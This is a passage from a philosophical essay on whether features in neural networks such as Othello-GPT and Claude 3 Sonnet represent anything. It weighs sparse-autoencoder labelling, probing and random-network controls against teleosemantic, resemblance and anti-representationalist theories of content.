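
They add three conditions to exclude trivial cases:

- The model is **learned** if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input.
- It is **emergent** if no simple function can read it from the output.
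- It is **causal** if some aspect of the output depends on it in a predictable way.

Most of Othello-GPT's board seems to meet all three. Working out who owns each disc from the moves is complicated, a list of legal moves doesn't reveal the whole board in any simple way, and the edits change the predictions as expected. But the information about empty squares probably isn't learned in this sense. A square is occupied if it appears in the list of moves or is one of the four in the centre, and a linear function can check that. Nanda and colleagues found this information after the attention step of the first layer, where their probe distinguishes empty from occupied squares 98.9 per cent of the time.

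The definition depends on which functions count as simple. If only linear probes count, the random-games network has a model of "mine" and "yours" but not of black and white. If two-layer probes also count, it has both. This is reasonable for a definition meant for use in experiments, but it means the definition can't replace a theory of content. Teleosemantics and Shea's account favour "mine" because of how the later layers use the feature, regardless of which probe the researcher chose.

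### From Othello to ordinary text

Othello-GPT shows that learning to predict a sequence can produce states that track something not stated in the sequence. This also happens in networks with other designs. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all seven learned the board layout and developed very similar features for it.

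But Othello is an especially favourable case, because every move in the training games is legal and the list of moves always determines the state of the board. Ordinary text contains lies, fiction and mistakes, and there are no rules for working out the state of the world from what people write.

Ordinary text may also be more like championship games than random ones, since people write for a purpose and avoid most of what they could say. The championship network learned from far fewer games, which may explain its poor results. The taxi experiments suggest that variety matters too. Vafa and colleagues added variations to the shortest routes and trained a larger network on ten times as many journeys, but its compression score was no better, at 0.05.

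They also tested language models on puzzles that give clues about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed all the seats. But its compression score was only 0.21, because when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. The highest score among the eight models was 0.53. These models are now several generations old, and because the test relied on their written answers, it shows little about their internal states.

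Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect general-purpose systems to have at most local world models, which apply only to some inputs. A language model might track the board accurately when it reads a game record but have nothing comparable for most conversations. They also doubt that the maps Gurnee and Tegmark found in language models were learned in their sense, since word counts already contain an approximate linear model of geography. In Othello, researchers can check whether the input already contains the board because they know exactly how the moves determine the board. For cities, they would first have to specify what counts as the input, because a simple function of one sentence may recover much less than a simple function of word counts from the whole training text.

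## Labelled features extracted from large language models

Researchers who probe Othello-GPT know in advance to look for the board's 64 squares. Nobody has a comparable list of properties for a language model trained on ordinary text, and a probe can find only properties that a researcher has thought to label. Many researchers therefore extract features first and name them afterwards. This has led to what may be the field's most common claim about representation, that a particular feature in a model represents a landmark, an emotion or a kind of programming error.

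### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual method relies on two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent meaningful properties as directions in activation space. The superposition hypothesis is that a layer can have many more of these directions than it has dimensions. A space with a thousand dimensions can contain only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. These interfere little with one another if only a few are in use at a time.

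A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to find these directions. They train it on the activations of one layer of a finished model and leave the model itself unchanged. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the equations. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers, one for each feature i:

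fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where wᵢ and bᵢ are weights that it learns. The second half, the decoder, has a direction dᵢ for each feature. It multiplies each direction by its feature's number and adds up the results to rebuild the activation:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Researchers call the collection of directions a dictionary. If every direction has length 1, training minimises the average of

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

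The first term is the error in the reconstructed activation. The second penalises the total activity of the features, so that most are zero for any given input, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions, with (1, 0) as the direction for dogs and (0, 1) as the direction for curly hair. A text about a poodle produces the activation (3, 4). An autoencoder with only these two directions can rebuild it by setting the dog feature to 3 and the curly-hair feature to 4, at a penalty of 7λ. If the dictionary also contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), that feature alone can rebuild the activation with a value of 5, at a penalty of 5λ. Training will favour the second solution, and a researcher will probably label the new feature "poodles".

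Neither term of the loss depends on what an input means or what the language model predicts from it. Researchers hope that a dictionary that reconstructs activations from few parts will contain the parts the model itself uses.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65 per cent of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use.

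### From examples to a label

The features in a dictionary are initially identified only by number. To label one, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what those texts have in common. Since nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, researchers usually use another language model to do it.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure to label features and score the labels in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages that strongly activated a feature and asked it to label the feature with a short description. A second copy then received the label and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. The label's score was the share of correct predictions, so guessing would score about 0.5.

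This procedure compares the activating passages only with random ones, so a wrong label can easily score well. Suppose a feature activates on any word beginning with "coff", and that 49 of the 50 activating passages are about coffee while one is about a coffin. If none of the 50 random passages mentions coffee, the label "coffee" will be correct for 99 of the 100 passages.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined public feature dictionaries for Llama 3.1, an open language model with 32 layers. A feature in layer 29 with the automatic label "references to coffee" was also active for "coffin". Another feature, supposedly for Morocco, was active for other words containing "mor". A third, labelled as relating to exposure to hazards and influential experiences, was just as active for exposure in photography.

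Ronge and colleagues found that the coffee feature also affects whether the model writes "coffin", an effect its label had missed. They gave the model the words "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the", which it normally continued with text about a coffin. When they strongly suppressed the feature, the model wrote about a casket instead, so only the word changed. The feature is close to the end of the network, where the remaining layers do little except choose the next token. On a theory like Millikan's, its content should therefore concern the letters "coff" and not the drink.

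A different feature, in layer 18, fits its label "mentions of coffee and related terms" much better. It was active for coffee in English, German and Japanese, so it can't just follow the spelling. When Ronge and colleagues amplified it, the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" changed from a margarita to coffee. The two features have almost the same label but behave quite differently. Joshi and colleagues write in their survey of methods that a successful automatic label shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but doesn't confirm what the feature does.

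### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known extracted feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. It is most active for references to the Golden Gate Bridge, which according to Anthropic can be in English, Japanese, Chinese or Greek. Pictures of the bridge also activate it, although Anthropic trained the autoencoder only on activations from text. The feature therefore tracks more than an English phrase.

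Templeton and colleagues wanted to show that the feature has what they call specificity, meaning that the bridge is reliably present when the feature is active. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand of the feature's activations on a scale from 0, for text unrelated to the bridge, to 3, for text that the feature "cleanly identifies". They report that the strong activations all fitted the label well. Weaker activations also occurred for similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions.

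A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that weak activations are far more common than strong ones. The median text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge, according to Templeton and colleagues' own ratings. If the feature's content is simply that the text concerns the bridge, about half or more of its activations are false positives.

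A commenter on the post replies that strong activations matter more because removing weak ones changes the model's predictions less. This suggests treating activation strength as part of the vehicle. A stronger activation might mean that the text is more closely related to the bridge, in which case a weak activation for another suspension bridge would be correct. A weak activation for a text about tax law would still be a mistake, unless later layers ignore activations that weak.

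On Millikan's theory, the feature could represent the bridge, just as the vervet monkeys' calls represent eagles, despite frequent false alarms. To establish that it does, researchers would have to show that the feature's effect on later layers improves predictions when the text concerns the bridge and not otherwise.

The most famous evidence comes from *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's public demonstration from May 2024, in which amplifying the feature made the model's replies focus on the bridge whatever the user had asked. With enough amplification, the model described itself as the bridge, according to *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*.

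The demonstration shows that later layers respond to the direction, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary text, because the feature was fixed at ten times its highest normal activation. The later layers presumably never received such a value during training, so training can't have selected their response to it. Similarly, flooding a frog's visual system with signals might make the frog strike at nothing, but this wouldn't reveal what its normal signals represent.

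The two tests also don't determine which of several contents the feature has. It might represent that the text has mentioned the bridge, or that the text is likely to mention it next. A researcher could distinguish these with a passage such as "To drive from San Francisco to Sausalito, you cross the". If the feature were strongly active before the name appeared, it would be doing more than recording a mention.

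The feature might also be what Millikan calls a pushmi-pullyu representation, which both describes and directs. Its descriptive content would be that the text concerns the bridge, and its directive content would be to make words about the bridge more probable. Amplifying the feature then produces the directed output even though the description is false. This reading fits the demonstration well, but only if the feature normally has both roles.

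### Two training histories

A theory based on function has to account for two training processes, the autoencoder's and the language model's. The autoencoder's feature exists because it helped the decoder, its consumer, to rebuild activations at a low penalty, so its function within the autoencoder is to help with reconstruction. The language model never used this feature during its own training, because the autoencoder didn't exist yet.

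A claim about what the language model represents must therefore be about something in the model, most plausibly the direction dᵢ. This direction needs its own consumer and history, because training doesn't give every direction in a network a function.

Removing the direction while the model processes ordinary text would be a better test for a consumer than extreme amplification. If predictions about the bridge got worse while other predictions stayed the same, that would show that later layers use the direction at its normal strength. Repeating the removal on copies of the model saved during training would help show the direction's history. Nobody outside Anthropic can do this for Claude 3 Sonnet, but the Pythia family of open language models includes such copies.

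Claude 3 Sonnet had also gone through further training after it learned to predict text. Templeton and colleagues studied this final version but say their method also works on the earlier one. Suppose the direction was already useful before the further training. Then, like the state that leads to "Warsaw", it gained a new function only if facts about its subject affected whether the later training preserved it.

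### Labels in networks that never learned

An experiment parallels the theoretical distinction between having a good label and having a function. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with untrained versions and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. As a control, they also ran the trained models with a new random vector for every occurrence of every word, so that no word had a consistent effect.

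Another language model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and used the labels to tell real activations from false ones. In many settings, the labels for the random networks worked about as well as those for the trained networks, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between random and trained networks was wider in the smallest models than in the largest.

On a teleosemantic theory, states of a random network represent nothing because they have no functions. A high score for a label therefore can't establish that a feature represents what the label names. Resemblance theorists should agree if they think a correspondence must explain a system's success to count as representation, because a random network doesn't succeed at anything.

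Random networks can produce features with good labels because every occurrence of a word starts with the same vector. Random layers scramble these vectors but mostly keep different words apart, so an autoencoder can still find a feature for a single word. One feature from an untrained Pythia model was active for "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, running shoes or medical simulators.

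Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random networks differed in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, whereas features in random networks stayed tied to one or a few words. Some features in trained networks responded to many words and still had accurate labels. The Golden Gate feature's responses across languages and to pictures are therefore better evidence that training shaped it than a high label score would be. Autoencoders may still find something extra in trained models, and Heap and colleagues claim only that the usual scores don't reveal it.

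### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made the dictionary random instead. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and a dictionary of 73,728 features. In one version, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The partly random dictionaries did nearly as well as normal ones:

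| Test | Normal training | Partly random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a given property with single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, the researchers replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeded if the model then placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as the language of its people.

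These results are less damaging to sparse autoencoders than they sound, because the partly random features could still have learned a great deal about their targets. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and also have a similarity of 0.6 to a target at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

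With completely random directions, a stricter comparison, the score for editing facts fell to around 0.6 and the share of variation explained fell to 0.58. But in one setting, random directions did as well as the normal dictionary at finding properties with single features, both scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues explain that, among tens of thousands of features, some will match any given property by chance. The single-feature test should therefore count for little, but the editing test seems to detect something that random directions lack.

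They also tested whether autoencoders can find known directions. They built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time and some active much less often than others. Four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variation. Three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the known directions, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth found 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well even when most of the directions it uses are wrong. The artificial data lacked the correlations between features found in real networks, so the exact percentages may not apply to language models.

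### Splitting and absorption

The features that researchers find also depend on the size of the dictionary. A single feature in one dictionary often corresponds to several narrower features in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. The million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for popular tourist attractions that is active for both the Eiffel Tower and the Golden Gate Bridge, whereas the largest dictionary has a feature for the bridge alone.

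Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled way to choose between such decompositions. They question whether one choice has to be correct, since biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating only one level as real. This is a good reply if the model uses both the broad and the narrow direction. Later layers might use the broad one to predict words like "visitors" and the narrow one to predict "San Francisco", and training could have given each its own function. But researchers choose the size of the dictionary after training, so that choice can't give either direction a function.

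Pluralism also doesn't help if the features are unstable. According to the forum post about Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, only seven of 22 safety-related features from the smallest dictionary reappeared in some form in the largest. A commenter objects that the published lists were probably incomplete, so more of the 22 may exist in the largest dictionary. The count is informal, but a feature that depends on the details of an autoencoder's training is a poor candidate for a part of the language model.

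Absorption is a more specific defect, in which a narrower feature takes over some of the cases a broader one would otherwise cover. The poodle feature rebuilds (3, 4) by itself, so the penalty is lower if the dog feature stays at zero for that text. The encoder can learn to do this with the weights (1, −0.75), which give 3 for a dog without curly hair at (3, 0), but 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0 for the poodle. A researcher who sees the dog feature respond to terriers and spaniels will label it "dogs", although it stays at zero for every poodle.

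The feature's failure to activate for the poodle is an error in the autoencoder, not a misrepresentation by the language model. The activation (3, 4) still scores 3 along the dog direction, so a later layer that reads this direction would respond to the poodle as it does to other dogs. Researchers therefore need to check the direction itself, not just the feature's reported value, before attributing an error to the model.

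Newer methods address some of these problems. TopK autoencoders replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features, while crosscoders learn features that span several layers. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of inputs that differ in some properties. Under certain assumptions, these autoencoders provably recover the properties that vary, apart from their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them, just as training a network on cows in meadows doesn't require it to separate cows from grass.

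By 2026 researchers disagreed about what to do next. Korznikov and colleagues want stricter tests but say their results do not show that the whole approach fails. Ronge and colleagues recommend concentrating on reliable prediction and control of a model's output instead of interpreting its internal states. Joshi and colleagues describe a related trend, "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers judge methods by measurable results. A feature could be useful by this standard even if its label were wrong, so its usefulness does not establish whether it represents anything.

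### Relations between features

A single feature can't resemble the Golden Gate Bridge in the resemblance theorists' sense, which is structural correspondence and requires relations between several states. The obvious relation between features is the angle between their directions. *Easily Interpretable Summary* reports that the features closest to the Golden Gate feature by such a measure concern other things in San Francisco and California.

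This arrangement could affect later processing. If the directions for the Golden Gate Bridge and San Francisco have a similarity of 0.5, setting the first feature to 10 raises the score along the second by 5. A later neuron that reads the San Francisco direction will also respond to the bridge, without a separate connection for it. The closeness of the two directions would be a simple case of an exploited correspondence, because it would help explain how the model predicts text about the city from a mention of the bridge.

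Researchers could test whether the model relies on the relation between the bridge and San Francisco directions by changing the angle between them while preserving the strength of the bridge feature. If the model became worse at predicting text about San Francisco after mentions of the bridge, that would show it relies on the relation. Amplifying one feature doesn't test this, because a bridge direction with no meaningful neighbours could still make the model write about the bridge.

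Good labels aren't evidence of such relations either. In the dictionaries with completely random directions, Korznikov and colleagues fixed all the angles before the encoder learned which texts should activate each feature. There is no reason to expect those angles to match relations between cities, landmarks or emotions, yet some individual features picked out properties well. A resemblance theorist therefore needs to study the arrangement of the directions separately and show that it comes from the model, not the autoencoder.

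### The sentiment neuron and global representation

Some philosophers and researchers doubt that individual features are the right place to look for content. A case from before sparse autoencoders became common shows why. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron, which became known as the sentiment neuron, whose activation indicated whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value also made the network write more positive or more negative reviews.

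*On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) re-examined the sentiment neuron. Removing it hardly affected how well a separate classifier identified sentiment from the remaining neurons, and sometimes improved the result. A classifier that used 100 randomly chosen neurons did better than one that used the sentiment neuron alone. Information about sentiment was therefore spread widely through the network.

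This counts against calling the neuron the network's only representation of sentiment. The neuron may still represent sentiment, because a part can have a function that other parts share, as each kidney does. Like any probe, the classifier shows only where information was available. To find out whether the network used the neuron to write reviews, a researcher would have to remove it and measure the effect on the network's own predictions.

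A more general objection is that content belongs to the whole pattern of activity and weights, so no smaller part represents anything by itself. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon defended a version of this in 1990. They trained a small network to judge whether each of 16 propositions was true, and argued that no separate part stored any particular proposition. Every weight contributed to many answers, and a second network trained on one extra proposition had different weights throughout.

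The usual reply is that a pattern spread over many neurons can still be a single direction, which a later neuron can read with one dot product. If superposition is correct, researchers can still look for one direction per property, though it would be a mistake to look for one neuron or one weight per property.

Selective interventions support this reply. If everything in a network depended equally on everything else, changing the country it associates with Paris should also disturb the language it associates with Paris. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, edits often changed one fact and preserved the others. However, each edit transferred a whole set of feature values, which a separate training process had selected. These results support an intermediate position, in which content belongs to groups of features that work together, but they don't support giving each numbered feature its own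 label.

The objection also affects the two theories differently. A resemblance theorist can accept much of it, since a point on a map gets its content partly from its relations to other points. Teleosemantics can allow parts that only work together, since a heart has the function of pumping blood even though it needs the rest of the body to do so. But a version that bases function on history must then explain why training preserved this particular part. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, according to their combined effect on the loss, so it may sometimes have preserved a pattern of many features with no separate explanation for each one.

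Researchers could look for such cases by changing a feature in many contexts. If raising the Golden Gate feature by the same moderate amount always made words about the bridge more probable, it would be reasonable to say that the feature represents the bridge. If the effect depended heavily on which other features were active, the combination of features would be a better candidate for what represents it. Ronge and colleagues found that the effects of amplifying features in Llama 3.1 varied with the layer, the context and the strength of the amplification, although they tested too few examples to say how common this is.

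## Whether the two accounts compete, combine or both fail

Teleosemantics seems best suited to detectors, such as a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, while resemblance accounts seem best suited to maps, such as the arrangement of a language model's activations for cities. If detectors and maps are different kinds of thing, researchers could use a different theory for each. Some philosophers deny that detectors and maps differ in kind, and others reject both theories.

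### Do detectors have structure too?

In a liquid thermometer, a higher column goes with a higher temperature, so the order of the heights matches the order of the temperatures. This is a structural correspondence, even though a thermometer is a typical detector. Alex Morgan argued on similar grounds that detectors are structural representations. Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, agree, and treat detectors as a limiting case that differs from maps only in degree. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, argues that structural representations are just analog representations, which include thermometers and clocks with hands.

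Nirshberg and Shapiro point out that a frog's fly detector, like a map, explains success by corresponding with the world. This counters a possible reply from resemblance theorists, who might say that only a map's correspondence explains success. If the detector fired as often as before but no longer in the presence of flies, the frog would strike just as often but catch fewer flies. The detector's activity explains why the frog strikes, but its correspondence with flies is needed to explain why the frog catches them.

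Gładziejewski and Miłkowski defend the distinction with the example of a thermostat, in which a metal strip bends as the room warms and so controls a furnace. They imagine altering the strip so that its shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C. The thermostat will still work, they argue, provided that the strip takes this shape only at 33 °C and the shape puts the furnace in the right state. The order of the shapes therefore doesn't matter, whereas a map with its towns in the wrong order is useless.

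This reply assumes a furnace that responds separately to each shape, but an ordinary thermostat has one switch. Suppose the strip bends by one unit per degree and the furnace runs whenever the bend is below 20 units. If the altered strip bends by only 18 units at 33 °C, the furnace will heat a room that is already hot. The order of the shapes matters here because it lets a single threshold handle every temperature, but the thermostat never compares one shape with another.

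Many features in networks are like the ordinary thermostat. Suppose a model's activations for songs lie along a direction in order of release date, and a later neuron fires for any song past a certain point along it. The neuron can pick out songs released after 1980 only because the order along the direction matches the order of the dates. If an experiment showed that the model relies on this neuron, researchers could claim that the model uses the order of the dates, but not yet that it uses the distances between them, as a map reader uses distances on a map.

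Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also distinguish detectors from maps by what controls them. A driver who knows her route well turns left because she sees the church, while one who follows satellite navigation turns left because of what the device has worked out from its stored map. Internal processes can likewise run through a structural representation without the surroundings driving every step. By this standard, Othello-GPT's board features look like detectors, because the list of moves determines them at each turn. To show something more map-like, researchers would have to find a network that runs through possible future positions before it chooses a move.

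### From a cricket's ear to a rat's map

Artiga thinks the two sides have been talking past each other, because "using a correspondence" can mean several things. He gives five definitions, each stricter than the one before, with an example that satisfies each:

| What the system must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Rely on states that correspond to conditions | A cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when it picks up a bat's ultrasound |
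| Also rely on relations between the states | A bee that learns that a colour predicts sugar |
| Have a part that responds to those relations | A brain that assigns two features to one object when their neurons fire in step |
| Perform varied operations on the states | An insect that compares a remembered view of a feeding place with its present view |
| Do all this without current input | A rat that plans a route |

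Artiga separates the cricket from the bee by asking whether weakening the match between relations would make the animal less successful. Suppose the cricket's cell normally fires 50 times as fast when it is on as when it is off, and a drug raises this to 100 times. The cricket will still escape from bats, so the relation between the two states is irrelevant. Suppose instead that a child paints a garden's flowers pink, and the local bees learn to associate pink with nectar. Their association is strong, but the link between pink and nectar will disappear when the paint wears off. They will then do worse than bees that learned to associate yellow with nectar in a field of sunflowers.

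Artiga argues that none of the five definitions supports the popular view that using a correspondence is what makes something a clear case of representation. The loosest definition includes the cricket's cell, and the next includes simple learning, which may involve only two connected detectors. The stricter definitions add abilities such as working without current input, and these abilities, rather than the use of a correspondence, may be why the rat's map seems so clearly to represent something. The added abilities also don't reliably occur together. For example, a body clock can keep time for days without daylight, even though it only detects the time.

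This is a strong argument about what qualifies a state as a representation, but Artiga explicitly sets aside the question of what determines that state's content. Planning without input might make the rat's place cells a clear case of representation, while their correspondence with the maze determines what they represent. A resemblance theory of content could therefore be correct even if his argument succeeds.

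Transformers very easily meet one of Artiga's conditions, sensitivity to a relation between two states. An attention head sets how much information it takes from an earlier word by computing the dot product of a vector for the current word and a vector for the earlier one. This makes it sensitive to a relation between these two states, even in an untrained model. Researchers still need to show that the relation matches one in the world, such as the distance between two cities, and that the match helps the model succeed.

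The definitions would also make papers about "internal maps" more precise. Recovering coordinates with a probe isn't enough to meet even the loosest definition, but editing single squares in Othello-GPT is. To meet the stricter definitions, researchers would have to change the relations between states without changing each state's own link to the world.

### Combining function with structure

Teleosemanticists also rely on correspondence. Millikan requires a mapping between signs and the conditions they represent. For example, the time and place of a beaver's splash correspond to the time and place of the danger. Neander appeals to second-order similarity, in which similarities among an animal's states match similarities among the things they represent. This could explain how an animal represents a shade of green that none of its ancestors saw, since the new state would fall between the states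 for two familiar shades.

Resemblance theorists need something like function to say which of many correspondences determines what a state represents. Coelho Mollo describes a dilemma in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*: theories that use functions to determine content have trouble choosing between several contents that fit the same history, while theories that don't use them allow a state to represent so many things that it is hardly ever wrong.

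Gładziejewski's own theory combines two factors, similarity and use. Mamak and Miłkowski summarise it as four conditions:

- The vehicle is structurally similar to its target.
- This similarity allows the vehicle to guide the system's actions towards the target.
- The vehicle can still do so when it is detached from the target.
- The system can detect errors in the vehicle.

Othello-GPT meets the second condition if predicting a move counts as an action, because edits to its board features change the moves it predicts. Whether it detects errors is less clear. Later layers sometimes correct a feature that an earlier layer set wrongly, but they may just be adding the results of more rules. To count this as error detection, researchers would have to show that some part of the network responds to the mismatch between the earlier and later layers.

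Mamak and Miłkowski reject the detachment requirement, at least in a strong form, because a perceptual state can represent something while still in contact with it. In *Szaleństwo, a nie metoda*, an earlier review of Gładziejewski's book, Miłkowski also argued against the claim that only structural representations are genuine.

Shea combines the theories differently. He always relies on task functions, but allows different relations to determine content in different cases. Whichever relation explains the system's success at its task determines the content. A feature for one square in Othello-GPT could represent who owns the disc on that square because of a correlation, while a relation between two states in another network could represent distance because of a structural correspondence. On this view, researchers have to specify both the task and the relation before they can say what a feature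 represents.

A pluralist can go further and apply different theories to different parts of one system. According to predictive processing, a theory in cognitive science, the brain contains a hierarchy of models. Each model predicts the activity of the one below and receives an error signal showing how wrong the prediction was. A pluralist might say that the models represent the world because their structure resembles the world's causal structure, while the signals between them get their content from their functions. A prediction would then represent a state of affairs, and an error signal would represent the difference between the prediction and what happened.

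The same division could apply to Othello-GPT. The weights that determine which squares lie in a line might represent the board's layout by resemblance, while the activation for C4 represents who owns the disc there because of the activation's function. This is reasonable as long as it is clear what each theory is meant to explain. But if researchers can choose a theory after seeing their results, they will usually find one that supports the label they prefer. They could avoid this by stating in advance which theory they are using and what result would count against the label.

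### Starting from computation

Coelho Mollo proposes using functions to determine what a system computes before asking what it represents. He favours a view of computation on which a computer is a mechanism whose function is to transform inputs into outputs according to a rule. It miscomputes if its function is to follow one rule but it follows another. This definition doesn't mention content, so it can help to explain content without circularity.

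Under the proposal, only states that take part in the computation can be vehicles of representation. This excludes blood vessels in a brain and fans in a laptop, but it would exclude very little in a neural network, since every neuron takes part. It does exclude the features of a sparse autoencoder, though not the matching directions in the model.

A state's role in the computation also limits what it could plausibly represent. Llama 3.1's layer-29 "coffee" feature, for example, affects whether the model writes "coffin". A researcher who followed Coelho Mollo would describe such effects before labelling the feature. Coelho Mollo accepts that this won't settle every case. In the network trained on cows that always stood on grass, the computation is the same whether the feature represents cows or grass.

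### Checking one source against another

Mamak and Miłkowski note that one vehicle can belong to several classifications at once. The same activity in the visual cortex might carry information about an object's shape for one process and about its motion for another. They call the resulting set of matches a correspondence network. A system can check indirectly whether its representations are accurate by comparing information from different sources and detecting inconsistencies.

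They apply this strictly to the frog. When amphibians swallow a dummy insect, they don't seem to notice a conflict between what they see and what they feel on the tongue. If so, the frog's fly detector may not represent anything.

Mamak and Miłkowski's view would change how researchers interpret representational similarity analysis, the method used to compare colour words with perceived colours. They value the method for revealing how states cluster into categories. But it reduces each pair of items to a single number, which discards information such as how an object's parts fit together, and it doesn't show whether later processes use the similarities it finds. They advise researchers who suspect a representation to look for the mechanisms that evaluate it.

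A researcher could give a multimodal model a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge with the caption "Brooklyn Bridge". If some internal state responded to the mismatch, and changing that state affected whether the model questioned the caption, this would be the kind of evidence Mamak and Miłkowski want. It would be better evidence than finding that the photograph and the caption both activate a feature for bridges.

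Their requirement still seems too strong as a condition on all representation. If the caption and an edited photograph both wrongly indicated the Brooklyn Bridge, the two sources would agree, so the model would detect no error, yet it would be wrong about which bridge was there. A model can detect an error only if there is already a standard that makes it an error.

### Explaining a network without content

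Anti-representationalists think scientists can explain cognition without attributing content to internal states. One of them, Matej Kohár, argues that a mechanism's success depends on the structure of its parts, so similarity between those parts and the world adds nothing to the explanation. Mamak and Miłkowski reply that similarity is a relation between two things, so it can't depend on only one of them.

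The reply is correct, but Kohár could explain a rat's success by describing its place cells and the maze separately, without mentioning that they are similar. Similarity adds a general explanation of why many different rats succeed in many different mazes, which is that their cells match their mazes. This advantage is smaller for Othello-GPT, because the rules of the game never change, and greater for a model whose surroundings can change while its internal states stay the same, as when a country moves its capital.

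According to Mamak and Miłkowski, Marco Facchin separates two questions that theories of structural representation often treat as one, namely what makes a state a representation and whether its content explains what the system does. Facchin argues that even a generous mixture of theories fails to answer these questions satisfactorily, and that it would be better to give up on representation.

An interpretability paper that followed this advice would replace "this direction represents that the disc on C4 is mine" with a description of when the direction is active and how editing it changes the predicted moves. The paper would keep all its measurements and could still call a move illegal, because the rules of Othello determine that. But it couldn't explain an illegal move by saying that the network was wrong about the board. It could say only that a state that usually occurs with one arrangement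 of discs had occurred with a different one.

The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack argues in *The physics of representation* (2020) that intelligent systems need representations. His example is a greyscale photograph of his cat, with 1,434 by 1,076 pixels and 256 possible shades for each. There are 256¹⁵⁴²⁹⁸⁴ possible images of this size, a number with about 3.7 million digits. No system could memorise the right response to each one, so a system that copes with new images must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world. He concludes that states in both brains and artificial networks are representations in the philosophical sense.

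The argument gives good reason to expect structured internal states. It is less effective against anti-representationalists, who can accept that such states exist and correspond to the world but deny that they have content. Poldrack also notes that there is no single correct way to measure how similar activity patterns are, so different measures may suggest different structures.

### Content as a gloss or an interpretation

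The philosopher Frances Egan takes a less drastic position. She thinks a computational theory explains how a system works by specifying the mathematical function it computes. She treats claims about what the system's states represent as a gloss that connects the computation to whatever the researchers want to understand. The gloss can be useful even though it doesn't state a further fact about the system.

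On Egan's view, two researchers can label the same feature "Golden Gate Bridge" and "text about the Golden Gate Bridge" without disagreeing about the model, because each label might suit a different purpose. A label that led researchers to expect the wrong effects would still be bad, because it wouldn't help them understand the computation. A paper would present its label as a convenient description and state the label's purpose.

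This fits much of what interpretability researchers do but, like Harding's choice to stipulate the task, it makes misrepresentation depend on their purposes.

Interpretation-based theories start from the whole system rather than from individual features. According to philosophers such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has the beliefs and desires that the best overall interpretation of it would assign. Chalmers develops a related programme for AI in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He wants researchers to explain systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside, and ideally to log these attitudes as they change. He considers a system's internal mechanisms as well as its behaviour.

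"Golden Gate Bridge" isn't a proposition, so a list of active features isn't enough to show what a model believes. The same feature could be active whether the model believes that the bridge is in San Francisco, doubts it, or is writing a story in which it is true. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know how the feature combines with others and affects the rest of the model's behaviour. The paper's main claim would then be about an attitude of the whole model, and its claim about the feature would be part of the evidence.

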